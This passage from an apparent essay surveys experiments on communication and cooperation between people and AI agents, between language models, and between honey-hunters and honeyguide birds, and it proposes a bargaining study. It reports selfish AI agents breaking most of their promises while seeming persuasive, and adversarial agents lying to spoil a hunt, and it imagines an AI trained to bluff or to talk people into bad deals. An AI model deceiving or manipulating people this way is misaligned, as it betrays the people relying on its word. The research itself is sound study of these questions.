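The fair, cooperative and selfish agents all often got people to agree to cooperate, but many people then defected. People broke their word to machines more often than to each other. Only the fair agents, which sometimes broke their own promises, got as much cooperation from people as people got from each other. People cooperated less with the cooperative agents, which always kept their word, and some apparently saw them as easy to exploit. The selfish agents got the least cooperation. They broke most of their promises, though people rated their messages almost as highly as human ones.

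Everybody in this experiment could talk, so it can't show how much talking added. It shows that fluent agreement isn't enough when the speaker's conduct doesn't match it. In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov compared play with and without communication, and found more cooperation when players could communicate. Anwar and Georgalos say those games were played only once, so human promises seem to have some force even when they are made to a machine the person won't play again.

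Talking may also have to overcome people's reluctance to cooperate with an AI. In an online experiment with 3,552 people, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that trust, cooperation and coordination all fell when ChatGPT decided in their partner's place.

### Models talking to models

Language models also cooperate more when they can send each other messages, though this may have little to do with understanding each other. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran more than 19,000 ten-round games between copies of four small models. In half of the games, each player sent one sentence before every choice. With messages, mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points in each of the four kinds of game.

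One of these games, Harmony, needs no communication, because cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does, yet messages still helped. Without them, two of the four models behaved oddly. One switched between cooperating and defecting at every opportunity in 92 per cent of its games, often in step with its partner, which was bad for both. Across all four models, messages cut the rate of switching from 64 to 19 per cent. They seem to have helped at least as much by steadying each model's own play as by showing it what the other would do. Larger models may not need messages for this. Even with these four, messages made play less steady in 5 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting.

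In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), models could exchange words, numbers or random strings before playing one-shot games. As theory predicts, messages mattered less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. When two models with different assigned personalities met in a stag hunt, natural language reduced cooperation to 27 per cent, while the more random messages left it unchanged. Perhaps the models learned from the words that they were badly matched. But random strings inserted into the exchange reduced cooperation even between two models with cooperative personalities.

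*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) compared a four-player stag hunt with and without a round of one-word messages. Everybody gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the hare hunters get 3 points and the stag hunters get nothing. A player should hunt the stag only if the chance that all three others will is above 30 per cent, which means being about 67 per cent sure of each if they decide independently.

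*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) adds adversarial players to the four-player hunt, in which each player can broadcast one word. A merely selfish hunter again has no reason to lie, but a player who wants the hunt to fail can say "stag", go for a hare and leave the rest with nothing. This experiment comes closer than the others to including a speaker with hostile aims, though such a player can only spoil the hunt, not take what the others have.

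### Whistling to a bird

The greater honeyguide, a wild African bird, leads people to bees' nests. People take the honey, and the bird eats the wax they leave. The two species use very few signals to carry out the kind of trade that Grace thought people could not arrange with ants.

*Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* reports that, of 77 hunters surveyed who follow the birds, all but three said they make sounds on the way to keep the bird's attention. Nearly all of those whistle. Some learned a particular melody from their fathers, others say any whistle works, and half of the whistlers use the same whistles for their livestock. About a third also talk or sing to the bird, flattering it, flirting with it or pleading with it, as in "show me the honey, I will harvest and save some for you". The bird presumably doesn't understand the promise, but it can hear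 that somebody is still following. The survey can't show how much the sounds help, since that would require a comparison with hunters who kept quiet or made other noises.

The bird's side of the code is just as simple. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025) reports that honeyguides changed from a "chatter" call to an "indication" call as they neared a nest in 17 of 20 hunts. They made the same change on two recorded occasions when they led people to another animal instead. The paper concludes that the birds probably don't lead people to other animals as a punishment. But the code seems to have no separate call for "snake", so a hunter has to look before reaching in.

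A signal that carries very little information can evidently support cooperation if both sides want nearly the same thing and can soon see whether it has worked. "Follow me" and "I'm coming" are enough to get a hunter to a tree, but not to agree that the hunter will leave this nest alone in return for two next month. Similarly, red and green lights might let people share a road with an AI that had no language, but they couldn't express a deal like the one proposed for CoCo-Q, which involves trustees and money in escrow.

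Signals that carry little information also take repeated interaction to establish. Hunters learn their whistles from other hunters, and both species have had many chances to learn what happens after each signal. People and a new AI could develop a code this way only if the early mistakes did little damage.

### A harder test

In the experiments with people, players who could not chat still shared concepts. Both sides knew the rules and payoffs, and GPT-5.2 had learned from human text even when it could not chat. The human pairs also shared a language and much of a culture. The rise from 49 to 84 per cent is therefore weak evidence of what people would lose with a varelse.

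The stakes were also low. Anwar and Georgalos paid participants £14.89 on average, including £5 for turning up, and nobody could lose anything they already owned. The AI players were not very hostile either. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues describe excessive helpfulness as a prevalent feature of AI agents. Wang's selfish agents pursued their own points, but they had no more power than the students. None of these experiments gave one party both goals opposed to the others' and the power to take what it wanted.

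An experiment could come closer by using the bargaining game from the discussion of war, in which only the AI knows whether it is strong or weak. A person and an AI would have £200 to divide, and a random draw with the same odds and losses as before would settle any "fight". To give the AI a real incentive to bluff, the researchers would train it to keep as much as it could instead of telling it to act selfishly.

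Some pairs would play in silence, some with a light the AI could switch on, some with free conversation, and some with conversation and a way to check the AI's strength. In theory, the person does best to offer £48 and accept an even chance of a fight, whatever the AI says, so only the check should make fights rarer. If free conversation alone also made them rarer, that would be good evidence that talk between opponents can prevent more fights than the theory predicts.

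To study the effect of not understanding each other, as well as not talking, the researchers could add an AI trained without any human text and let both sides learn the rules by playing. They would also have to record how much money each person kept, since a persuasive AI might avoid every fight by talking people into very bad deals. Because the researchers could stop the game, it could not show how an AI would behave once nobody could stop it.
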